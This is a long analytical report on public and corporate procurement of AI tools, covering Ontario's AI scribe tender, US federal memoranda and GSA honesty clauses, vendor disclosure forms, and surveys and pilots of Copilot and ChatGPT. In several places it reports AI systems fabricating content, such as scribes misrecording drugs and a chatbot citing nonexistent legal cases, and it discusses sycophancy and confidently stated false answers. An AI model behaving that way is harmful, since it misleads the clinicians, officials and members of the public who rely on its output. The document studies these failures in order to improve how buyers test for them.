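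According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the Ontario minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors happened while the province was reviewing the scribes, not during appointments. That is true of the notes in the test, but the province later approved the systems that wrote them. The findings concern tools available up to the summer of 2025, so newer versions may be better. OntarioMD also tells doctors to check each note, though Ontario did not make them confirm in the software that they had done so. A doctor who was in the room has a good chance of spotting the wrong drug, but a missing detail is easier to overlook.

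### Privacy had many points but few checks

Press accounts of the audit often left out the largest part of the score sheet. In *Ontario civil servants routinely use unapproved AI*, for example, Reevely (2026) contrasted the 4 percent of points for accuracy with the 30 percent for a presence in Ontario. Both figures are correct, but privacy, legal and security criteria together carried 213 points, about 40 percent of the total, or 223 with bias controls, which Supply Ontario counted under privacy. The tender therefore doesn't show that Ontario valued a local office above the protection of patients' data.

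The weakness was in how evaluators checked these criteria. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five had not submitted their security threat and privacy risk assessments, although all 20 had declared that they kept the necessary documents. Supply Ontario tells clinicians that vendors had to provide at least one recognized certification, but the request for bids also let a vendor give a date by which it could supply its documents. When a vendor did send an audit report, evaluators looked at whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but they did not check whether it covered the risks of AI.

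Evaluators also took the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. To earn the bias points, a vendor had to describe how it tried to prevent bias but did not have to provide test results. This matters because a scribe that recognizes some accents poorly may write worse notes for patients who have them.

Vendors could therefore earn many of these points by stating that they met the criteria. In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026), Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff call this reliance on vendors' statements the audit's most significant finding, ahead of the made-up content. Both are family doctors who use AI scribes. They cite a report by the Investigative Journalism Foundation that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who did not exist. They want independent checks before Supply Ontario buys a province-wide medical records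 system.

Supply Ontario's summary of its criteria says, under security, that a scribe must warn the user if it failed to process part of a conversation. This is the only requirement in the summary that resembles one for honesty. The summary doesn't require a scribe to flag a drug name it may have misheard, a requirement that would have been useful given the test results.

One privacy requirement may even have made accuracy harder to improve. It bars vendors from using patient information to train their models, even with names removed, except to tailor the tool to the clinician who supplied it. There are good reasons for this rule, but a vendor that wants to train on realistic conversations has to find them elsewhere.

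### Supply Ontario's reply

The auditor recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy in future AI purchases. Supply Ontario disagreed, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave these qualities enough weight. The argument is reasonable in principle, because a buyer doesn't need to award points for something every vendor must have to compete. In this tender, however, vendors passed the mandatory stage by stating that they met the requirements, so that stage could exclude only vendors that said they did not.

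Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation to set minimum thresholds and agreed to require bias test results in future. Its current scribe contracts already required annual security audits. It promised only to consider live demonstrations. Without them, vendors might still be able to choose the best of several notes, which would make a threshold of 14 out of 20 much less useful.

### What Ontario's points could mean for a developer

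Supply Ontario now lists 29 approved vendors, and none is a large model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Small software firms usually build on a model that another company trained. Most of the points in the tender were for things that retraining a model could not improve, such as where the vendor is headquartered, its contract terms and its security documents.

Accuracy is different, since a better model might well write better notes. A vendor could have switched to another developer's model to earn more accuracy points, costing the first developer some revenue. But the vendor could also have improved its audio processing or its instructions to the model, and it stood to gain at most 20 points. Approval also did not guarantee sales, because clinicians still had to choose among the approved vendors. The tender documents show what Ontario rewarded but contain no evidence that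 any developer changed its training in response.

### Is Ontario typical?

No published study appears to have counted how often AI tenders reward accuracy, safety or honesty, or how many points they give each. The closest source is the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), a dataset of 17,865 contracts for AI, sorted by type of tool. It was built by having GPT-5 classify about 6.1 million public contracts. The dataset can help show what governments buy, but its description mentions no award criteria.

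*One Bad NOFO?* (2025) searched US federal grant notices for priorities and conditions about AI. The same method would suit tenders, but an agency awarding a grant isn't choosing a product. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) sets out requirements that a public buyer could put into a tender, including transparency and human oversight, but does not examine how often buyers use them.

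Ontario's tender could therefore be typical or unusual. The 30 percent for domestic presence, in particular, may reflect the province's economic policy more than how organizations buy AI.

### How US cities decide which harms count

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2023 and 2024 with 19 employees of seven US cities. One procurement specialist showed the researchers how her city had scored a past technology purchase. Ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration.

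Cities buy AI through the same procedures they use for school buses and pencils. For software, reviewers usually ask about security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's existing systems. They tend to assume that a program works as designed. That is often a fair assumption for payroll software, but it means the form has no place to ask how often a language model is wrong. One participant's team did not consider the risk of false answers when it was buying a chatbot, and the participant said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

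Which harms a city asked about depended largely on rules it had made before it bought any AI. In cities with an established privacy program, staff asked vendors where their training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Employees of cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke more favorably about AI for policing. A vendor could therefore have to answer hard questions about a product in one city but not in another.

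Even when staff asked for evidence of accuracy, they couldn't always interpret it. A privacy manager said that her department requested performance figures from vendors but could not tell whether the figures were good. Vendors measured performance on their own private data, so their results were hard to compare. Some refused to say how accuracy varied between demographic groups.

When vendors refused to share information, the outcome depended on whether reviewers could stop the purchase. One city's policy required a review before buying any AI system, and the official in charge rejected a product after its vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities could not block purchases, which went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards. If nobody can enforce a requirement, vendors have about as little reason to improve as they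 would if it were a criterion worth no points.

Three of the seven cities had already changed their procurement procedures to account for AI. Some added questions from the GovAI FactSheet, a vendor disclosure form, and some set up a separate AI review that also covered products outside the normal tender process. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are.

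### Tools too cheap to review

Changes to scoring sheets have no effect on purchases made without one. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI without a formal tender. Their nineteen interviews can't establish the exact share, but they show how cities come to acquire AI this way.

Cities usually let employees buy inexpensive items with a government purchasing card. A procurement director explained that the spending limits are meant to sort purchases by risk, on the assumption that the riskiest projects cost the most. This assumption fails for generative AI, because a free tool can handle sensitive records. In one case, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper consent process and could have exposed residents' information or confidential government business. The IT director who described the case said that his department often learned of such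 tools only after someone had bought them.

Cities also acquire AI without issuing a tender for it. One city paid $5 for a pilot of a generative AI tool, and the data company Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. Some cities adopt a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating its terms. Vendors also add AI features to software that cities already use. At least one city in the study centrally reviews everything from outside companies, including donations, so it is possible to review AI that arrives without a tender.

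Ontario's public servants had one approved generative AI website, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The Auditor General of Ontario found that between April and August 2025, 94 percent of their use of popular generative AI sites was on sites the province had not approved.

### The one-dollar federal offers

The US federal government has bought AI in a similar way on a far larger scale, and it bought the model developers' own products. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that any federal agency can use. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could get OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and six days later GSA (2025) announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT Enterprise previously cost the government $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*,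 so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

GSA introduced the new price by changing an existing contract, which did not require a tender or scoring ChatGPT against a rival product. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO's ruling on a competitor's complaint, describes the change. ChatGPT had been on GSA's contract with the reseller Carahsoft since June 2024, along with products from more than 300 other companies. Ask Sage, which sells generative AI to the government through the same reseller, argued that the $1 offer could lock agencies in and that ChatGPT did not meet federal security requirements. GAO dismissed the complaint without deciding either point, because it generally does not review changes to existing contracts. It also found that Ask Sage, as a supplier to Carahsoft, had no right to challenge the change.

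Some criteria still apply to these purchases. According to *Buy SI*, GSA's guide to its AI offers, cloud providers must have a federal security authorization or be in the process of getting one. The guide also advises agencies to try a tool with a small group before buying it widely. But price can hardly influence an agency's choice between a product that costs $1 and one that costs 47 cents, and there is no score sheet that records what does.

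GSA describes the offers as a way for agencies to try AI "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", which is a sensible reason for a low price. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026. It also quotes a paper by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, who argues that the trial weakens the buyer because employees build their work around the tool, and by the time the offer ends, switching is so disruptive that the agency has little bargaining power. If she is right, a later tender might not help much, because the agency would already depend on one of the bidders.

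In September 2026, GSA announced a new agreement under which agencies pay half price for OpenAI's models, and only for what they use. Anthropic now offers a 40 percent discount on usage. Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge less than 50 cents per agency, under offers that end in early 2027. OpenAI's and Anthropic's federal revenue now depends on how much employees use their tools. Employees may use a tool more because it is accurate, or because it is fast or pleasant to work with, and the developer earns the same either way.

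## Procurement frameworks and vendor disclosures: asking for safety and honesty

Buyers who want more honesty from a tool than Ontario's score sheet rewarded can draw on plenty of advice. The US government and the European Commission have published rules and model contract terms for buying AI, and a coalition of US cities and states has written a form for vendors to explain how their tools work. Some of these documents explicitly mention false answers, but few require anyone to check vendors' claims.

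### Two federal memoranda

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), a memorandum from President Biden's White House budget office known as M-24-18, set rules for US agencies buying AI. Some of its strictest rules covered generative AI that an agency buys for general use across several offices. Contracts had to make vendors follow best practices to prevent "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content". Vendors also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The memorandum encouraged agencies to ask for results on nine kinds of risk, including dangerous recommendations and "confabulation", meaning false statements that a model makes with confidence.

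Agencies also had to compare the available products on performance, cost, safety, security and trustworthiness before choosing one. A more honest model could therefore help a vendor win a contract, although each agency decided how much weight to give honesty.

For most purchases, the 2024 rules applied to tenders issued from March 23, 2025. Eleven days later, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22, replaced them. Developers had no time to retrain a model in response, so the 2024 rules provide no evidence about whether such requirements change training.

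The new memorandum focuses more on competition, American products and the risk of depending on one vendor. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes its aim as helping agencies acquire AI "quickly, competitively, and responsibly". It contains no requirement about false output and no request for red-team results.

The new rules on testing, however, are broader. Young had required agencies to use their own data for independent tests of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Vought applied this to AI contracts more generally and told agencies that the test data "should not be accessible to the vendor". Agencies must also test products before choosing one, as far as practicable. Vendors can't prepare for test questions they haven't seen. If the agency runs the test itself, they also can't pick the best of several attempts, as vendors in Ontario could have done.

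But the agency decides what to test, so one that measures only speed can comply as fully as one that counts false answers. Vought also suggests using staff feedback to guide improvements, which might favor a tool that is pleasant to use over one that corrects its users.

### Europe's voluntary clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offers text that public buyers can copy into their contracts. It covers systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, and a lighter version covers other AI. The Commission calls it a working document, not an official position.

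Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* says the high-risk version of the clauses covers risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The list includes accuracy but not admitting ignorance. The clauses are voluntary, so they bind a vendor only if a buyer puts them in the contract. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticizes the 2025 revision for leaving the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity almost unchanged, apart from a new reference to the AI Act.

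### A duty to acknowledge uncertainty

The US government has since added a requirement explicitly about honesty. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a contract clause, effective October 19, that requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a language model to give accurate answers to factual questions. They must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A separate set of "truth-seeking" directives, on which the Pentagon advised its own buyers in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), is discussed later.

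The government may test the model for truthfulness and suspend its use at any time, but it does not have to run any tests. If a change to the model materially reduces its truthfulness, the contractor has seven days to report the change. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, contractors use statements from their subcontractors and records of their own checks to show that they comply.

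The clause is unusual in mentioning training, but many vendors can only configure a model that another company trained. Its duties extend to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer may therefore have to comply if it processes an agency's questions on its own servers, but may not have to if the vendor runs the model. Nvidia had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for privacy, but a model's honesty depends largely on who trained it.

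The table sorts the main US requirements by the quality they concern and by who checks them.

| Requirement | Source | Concerns | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent false and harmful content | Young | Honesty and safety | None specified |
| Hand over red-team results | Young | Safety and honesty | Agency should be able to reproduce them, where practicable |
| Compare products before choosing | Young | Cost, performance, safety, security and trustworthiness | By the agency |
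| Test products before choosing | Vought | Whatever the agency tests | By the agency, where practicable |
| Test on the agency's own data during the contract | Vought; Young for AI affecting rights or safety | Whatever the agency tests | By the agency, or by the vendor under close monitoring |
| Make prices clear and switching easy | Vought; Young | Cost | None specified |
| Acknowledge uncertainty | GSA's clause, in Will | Honesty | Optional, by the government |

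### What 39 vendors disclosed

Cities and states rarely have the staff to run such tests, and many ask vendors to describe their own products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes a form for this called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as a tool's purpose, training data and performance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

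Two researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on four subjects, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. A score of 1 meant the FactSheet gave little or no relevant information. Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3.

On training data, 22 vendors scored 1. One of them wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Ten more vendors scored 2, usually because they named the type of data but not where it came from. For example, a vendor of software for reviewing building permits said it had used past project files from cities but didn't name the cities.

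Answers about performance were little better, although the form asks vendors how they measure performance and what level they have reached. Twenty-one of the 39 gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. Vendors that gave figures often left out what they had tested. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which could reflect an excellent tool or an easy test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products on the same questions.

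Several vendors answered the question about performance with business results. One said its tool cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 percent and reduced some tasks to between two and seven minutes. A buyer may well want to know this, but a tool can write a report quickly and still get it wrong. These vendors seem to have assumed that time savings would impress buyers, and some buyers may be impressed. A city finance specialist who spoke to the researchers said it didn't matter how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

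### Why vendors hold back

The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable register, and vendors treat them partly as advertising. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors must also complete a FactSheet to join the coalition. Its reviewers mainly check forms for completeness, not accuracy, so a vendor can meet this requirement with vague answers as well as with precise ones.

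Detailed disclosures are also risky for vendors because public records laws can force an agency to release them. One vendor feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another refused to describe its methods because they were "our edge". Small firms worry about this more because they often have no legal department to advise them.

Some vendors don't have the information buyers ask for. A company that builds its product on GPT-4, for example, can't describe the data OpenAI used. Several participants suggested replacing some questions with a list of common models to choose from. That would save vendors time, but buyers would learn nothing new about how the developer trained the model.

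Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a FactSheet can still be useful because it can start a conversation that brings out better information. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". That answer is uninformative by itself, but it gives an agency a reason to describe its own case and ask again. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it.

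This is a fair defense of the form as a first step, and the researchers advise buyers to add audits, pilots or tests. But a private conversation helps only the agency that has it, and agencies with few technical staff may not know what to ask next. The vendors in the study had also chosen to join a coalition that promotes disclosure, so others may reveal even less. The researchers did not examine whether a better FactSheet helped a vendor win contracts, and a developer would have a commercial reason to respond only if it saw such an effect.

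### From a principle to a contract term

Part of the trouble is that the form's questions are so open. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* proposes a way to make requirements more precise. It sorts them into five groups:

- **Transparency:** which outputs the tool must explain, to whom and when.
- **Human control:** when a person must approve or can override the tool's output.
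- **User competence:** what training staff need and how much information they can handle under time pressure.
- **Accountability:** what the tool must record, so that an auditor can later trace a decision.
- **Predictability:** who must approve a change in the tool's behavior and how users will learn of it.

A buyer turns a principle into a requirement, and then into a contract term. For example, the principle of human control could become a requirement that staff can override every recommendation and that the tool records both the recommendation and the final decision. The term can be mandatory, earn points when the buyer compares offers, or be part of a test the tool must pass before staff use it.

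Nobody has yet tested whether buyers who follow this method get better tools. Much of the method also concerns the software around the model, such as an override button or a log, which a vendor can add without changing how the model answers. None of the five groups is about honesty. The closest item, in the human control group, is a procedure for passing uncertain cases to a person, which works only if the tool can detect which cases are uncertain.

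### Making an honesty requirement testable

The same method can still turn GSA's duty to "acknowledge uncertainty" into a requirement a buyer can measure. As the duty is written, a vendor could try to satisfy it by adding "this may be wrong" to every answer. The following is a hypothetical measurable version for a tax department that wants a tool to help its call center.

The department's experts write 500 questions based on real calls. The manuals contain answers to 400 of them. For the other 100, the manuals have no answer or contradict each other, and the right response is to say so. Vendors don't see the questions in advance, and the graders don't know which tool wrote which answer.

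A correct answer earns 1 point. If the tool says that it doesn't know or that the manuals don't settle the question, it gets 0. A wrong or unfounded answer loses 3 points, even if it comes with a general warning. With this penalty, a tool should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. The department might choose this penalty if a wrong answer harms callers about three times as much as a right one helps them.

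To pass, a tool needs at least 240 of the 400 possible points. The table compares three tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 360 | 320 | 0 |
| Wrong or unfounded answers | 140 | 15 | 0 |
| "I don't know" or "the manuals don't settle this" | 0 | 165 | 500 |
| Score | −60 | 275 | 0 |

Only Tool B passes this test. Tool A gives the most correct answers and would win if the department counted only those, but it fails because it also makes up an answer to every question that the manuals leave open. Tool C never gives a false answer, but it fails because it never helps anyone.

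Using more questions makes a tool as good as B less likely to fail through bad luck. If the department used 100 questions and lowered the pass mark to 48, the chance of this would be about one in seven. With 500 questions, it is between 1 and 2 percent.

To give Tool B's vendor a reason to improve further, the department could also award one point on its main score sheet for every four test points above 240, up to 40 points out of 100. Tool B would earn almost 9. With a test score of 320 it would earn 20, and the extra points could decide a close competition.

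The department could also check for sycophancy by repeating some of the questions with the caller insisting on a wrong answer, then counting how often the tool drops a correct answer to agree. The contract should also require the vendor to repeat the whole test, with new questions, before switching to a new model. Vought already encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release.

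Even this requirement might not affect training. The vendor of Tool A could program it to refuse whenever its search of the manuals finds nothing relevant. If that stopped 80 of the 140 wrong answers, the tool's score would rise to 180 without any change to the model. To pass, the vendor would have to turn at least 20 more wrong answers into admissions of ignorance. In those cases, the search has found a passage, but the model misread it or the passage doesn't answer the question. Better instructions might be enough. If not, the vendor would need a model that is better at recognizing its own uncertainty, which it could get by switching to a rival developer.

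### What asking for documents can change

Vendors produce documents when asked. All 39 filled in a public form about their products, and buyers learned what most of the tools were for. It is less certain that asking makes vendors measure anything, since 18 named a measure but reported no result.

Asking for figures without checking them could put honest vendors at a disadvantage. Suppose two tools each answer 82 percent of a city's questions correctly. One vendor reports 82 percent, while the other tests its tool on easier questions and reports 95 percent. If the city chooses by the reported figures, the second vendor wins, and the first has an incentive to test on easier questions next time.

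A document request can give a developer a reason to change training only if someone checks the answers and the results affect who wins the contract. The 2024 memorandum came closest to doing both, because agencies had to obtain test results in enough detail to reproduce them, where practicable, and to compare products on safety and trustworthiness. The current federal rules require more testing but let each agency decide whether to test for honesty. GSA's clause makes honesty a contract requirement, but testing is optional and the clause applies only after the vendor has won. A vendor that fails could lose the contract, which is a real threat if the government runs the tests.

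## Surveys and pilots: what buyers say they want and what they measure

Private companies rarely publish their tenders, so most public evidence about how they choose AI comes from surveys of their managers. Governments have also published reports on pilots in which employees tried an AI tool at work for several months. The surveys record what buyers say they want, and the pilot reports show what buyers measured when they tried a tool.

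### New capabilities and familiar suppliers

The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, surveys executives at some of the world's largest companies every year. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the answers of 100 executives at Global 2000 companies. The sample was not random, and a16z warns that it may over-represent companies that are further ahead with AI.

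OpenAI was the most common supplier, with 78 percent of the companies using its models in their operations. Anthropic's share was 44 percent but had grown the most since May 2025. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives consistently named rapid gains in capability as the reason for adoption. Three-quarters of its customers used one of its newest models, while many of OpenAI's stayed with older ones that still worked well enough. Companies often added suppliers instead of replacing them, since 81 percent were using or testing at least three model families.

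a16z's investment gives it a reason to flatter OpenAI, so its finding that a rival was catching up is more believable than the opposite would have been. Figures from the data company Yipit on about 1,000 businesses also gave similar adoption rates. But Yipit's figures cover which models companies used, not why they chose them.

In the same survey, 65 percent of the companies preferred to buy from an established supplier when they could, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simple procurement. This preference mainly concerns applications, so it need not conflict with switching models for better capabilities. For example, a company can keep buying Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an AI assistant to Word, Outlook and Teams, while Microsoft changes the model it runs on. If the company adds Copilot to an existing contract, it may never compare the model's honesty with a rival's.

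"Capability" could mean many things, including fewer false answers. Just over half of the executives said reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI. One reason they gave was that accuracy and explainability increased their trust. Some buyers therefore seem to count accuracy as part of capability, but a16z published no figures on honesty.

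### Surveys by pollsters, analysts and consultants

Accuracy and security rank higher in other surveys. Morning Consult, a polling company with no investment at stake, surveyed 3,003 US managers in July 2026 for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Their main criteria for choosing AI were accuracy, security and compliance, and substantial shares of buyers were open to changing platforms. However, the survey included managers with a say in any kind of business decision, so some may never have chosen an AI tool.

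The Futurum Group, an analyst firm, asked 876 decision-makers how they select AI vendors. Expertise in AI came first at 52 percent, then data handling and privacy at 51 percent and price at 45 percent. The gap between the first two is too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size.

Price may matter more than these answers suggest. Constellation Research's *Here’s what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* (2026) draws on 67 articles about buyers from the first half of the year. It describes executives as shocked by how much they were spending on tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. A manager can sincerely rank privacy above price in a survey and still switch to a cheaper model after seeing the bill.

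Constellation also found that buyers distrusted vendors and feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would raise prices once customers depended on them. a16z reported rising trust in both companies, but its main evidence was that more companies would let a developer host its model for them directly. The two findings are compatible because a buyer can trust a developer to keep its data safe and still fear that it will raise prices.

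### Fear of errors and leaks is not the same as concern for honesty

In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 91 percent of business leaders named "data security, privacy, and risk concerns" as the top influence on their AI plans. KPMG combined the three concerns, so a leader worried only about hackers counted the same as one worried about false answers.

Buyers who worry about errors are closer to caring about honesty than buyers who worry about leaks. Two tools might each read 100 invoices and get 95 right. The first marks the other five as uncertain, so a clerk has to check only those. The second reports the same confidence for all 100, so the clerk must check every invoice to find the five mistakes. A buyer who asks only about accuracy will rate the tools equally, although the first is more honest. A buyer who worries about errors has good reason to reward that honesty, but can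 do so only by measuring how well a tool flags uncertain answers.

Buyers' fear of errors in their own work gives developers little reason to prevent wider harm. For example, a bank that uses a model to read invoices loses nothing if the same model gives a stranger dangerous medical advice.

Buyers also disagree about how often a tool should stop and ask. Nearly 60 percent of the businesses in KPMG's survey planned to have employees validate every output of their AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. But *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) describes buyers who wanted agents to complete whole workflows without waiting for a person, and who complained that tools "were not proactive enough". An agent that pauses when unsure would suit the first group but might annoy the second.

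### Too many tools and too little time

Yen's commentary in Fortune is based on her investment firm's survey of 123 senior managers. One-third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. In a crowded market, 69 percent of the tools the managers named came up only once. About 70 percent of the managers did not measure the effect of the AI they already had.

These managers had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance, and they worried about data leaks. But a company without time to test a tool can't easily find out how many errors it makes, so it has to rely on a referral, a familiar name or the vendor's own figures. This may partly explain why so many of the executives a16z surveyed preferred established suppliers.

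Yen advises vendors to build products that report their own benefits, such as time saved or output quality. This would help buyers who measure nothing, but it would also let the vendor choose the measure. A vendor can count minutes automatically, whereas finding confidently stated errors takes someone who knows the right answers.

Yen reports that buyers weren't asking for smarter models, which contradicts a16z's emphasis on capability. She invests in companies that build business tools, and those companies benefit if buyers want specialized products. Both surveys were also small, so neither is conclusive.

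### What government pilots measured

The UK government gave 20,000 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) defines the tool's value as better efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction. Two participating departments published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) covers a year in which 175 state employees used the business version of ChatGPT.

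| Pilot | Sample | Self-reported time saved | Satisfaction | Check on output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government | 20,000 licenses, 7,115 survey responses | 26 minutes a day | 7.7 out of 10 | Users' opinions only |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 licenses, 300 diaries | Between 1.3 hours saved and 0.6 hours lost per task | 72% satisfied | Blind scoring of a few tasks |
| Work and Pensions | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users surveyed | 19 minutes a day | Job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users', on a 7-point scale | Users' opinions only |
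| Pennsylvania | 175 users, 136 gave feedback | 95 minutes a day | 85% positive | Users' opinions only |

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey in which employees chose a range for the time they saved, such as more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range except the highest, which it counted as 60 minutes. Only 36 percent of license holders answered. If the rest had saved no time, the average would have been about 9 minutes. That is an extreme assumption, but people who had stopped using Copilot probably had less reason to fill in the survey.

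The Department for Work and Pensions tried to reduce this kind of bias by comparing users with colleagues who had no license and adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. This makes its estimate of 19 minutes more credible. However, licenses went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, who may have been keener in ways the survey didn't measure. The department also warned that some people tend to give positive answers whatever they think.

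Pennsylvania's figure is the highest and has the weakest support. Participants volunteered, and about half had never used ChatGPT. In the exit survey, they estimated that they used it for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes. If those estimates are right, 35 minutes with ChatGPT replaced roughly 130 minutes of work without it.

A state executive order directed Pennsylvania's agencies to weigh accuracy when they buy generative AI, but the pilot did not test for it. Inaccuracy still came up as one of five reasons employees used ChatGPT less than expected. One participant asked it about the law and found that the cases it cited did not exist or did not contain the law it described. The participant wrote that on legal questions "the answers were almost never correct". This person knew enough to check, but an average satisfaction score counts that user's rating no more than that of someone who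 never noticed a mistake.

### When a department checked the work

The Department for Business and Trade measured time savings more carefully. Employees kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department also asked whether they had used the result. If someone spent half an hour making an image that would otherwise have taken two hours, the raw saving was 1.5 hours, but the department counted half an hour lost if they discarded the image. It also counted time as lost when people spent it on tasks they attempted only because they had Copilot.

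This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and changed image generation from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Neither the cross-government trial nor Pennsylvania made a similar adjustment.

The department also watched 11 employees do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

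| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summarizing reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

For summaries, Copilot users were much faster and more accurate. For slides, they were faster but much less accurate, so a buyer that measured only speed would have recorded a success. For data analysis, they were slower and less accurate. Yet employees had been satisfied with Copilot in at least 74 percent of the data analysis tasks they recorded in their diaries, and thought it had saved them time.

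Eleven people are too few to establish how good Copilot was, and the two groups may have differed in skill. But the test shows that a buyer can check quality cheaply, and that the result may contradict what users report.

Asking users whether they saw false information is a poor way to measure how often it occurs. In the diaries, 22 percent of respondents said that Copilot had presented something false or misleading as fact, 43 percent said it had not, and 11 percent didn't know. The 43 percent includes people who received only correct answers and people who believed wrong ones. The department also found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on this.

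### From a pilot to a purchase

Governments and vendors use reported time savings as publicity. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania cited the 95 minutes when announcing an expansion of AI in state services. Microsoft promoted the British trial by writing that 20,000 government workers "reported saving time across all roles", although only 7,115 people answered the survey and 17 percent of them noticed no clear saving. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports the same kinds of results as Pennsylvania, with 85 percent of participants positive and savings of 30 to 60 minutes or more a day.

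Self-reports can still predict some purchases. If employees want to keep a tool, as 82 percent did in the cross-government trial, their managers will find it harder to cancel. Each of these pilots tried a single product, so the results could help a government decide whether to buy Copilot, but not whether to buy it instead of ChatGPT. The difference between 26 minutes and 95 minutes doesn't show that ChatGPT is the better tool, because the two governments studied different people in different ways.

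The surveys have a different weakness, which is that managers can name a criterion without saying how much speed or money they would give up for it. Almost nobody would say that accuracy is unimportant, but a purchase depends on that trade-off. Ontario's officials might well have called accuracy essential too, but they gave it 4 percent of the points. Satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, since people might like a tool because it works well or because it agrees with them. Researchers have tested the second possibility in separate experiments.

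None of this evidence covers training. The survey respondents were buyers, who don't see a developer's reward signals, and the pilots used already trained models. The employees' conversations didn't become training data either, since the Department for Business and Trade says Copilot excludes them, as OpenAI's business products do.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI has since introduced a model tailored to government use. That doesn't fill this gap, because OpenAI might have been responding to what agencies liked in pilots, to their security rules or to the size of the market.

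### Paying for each resolved case

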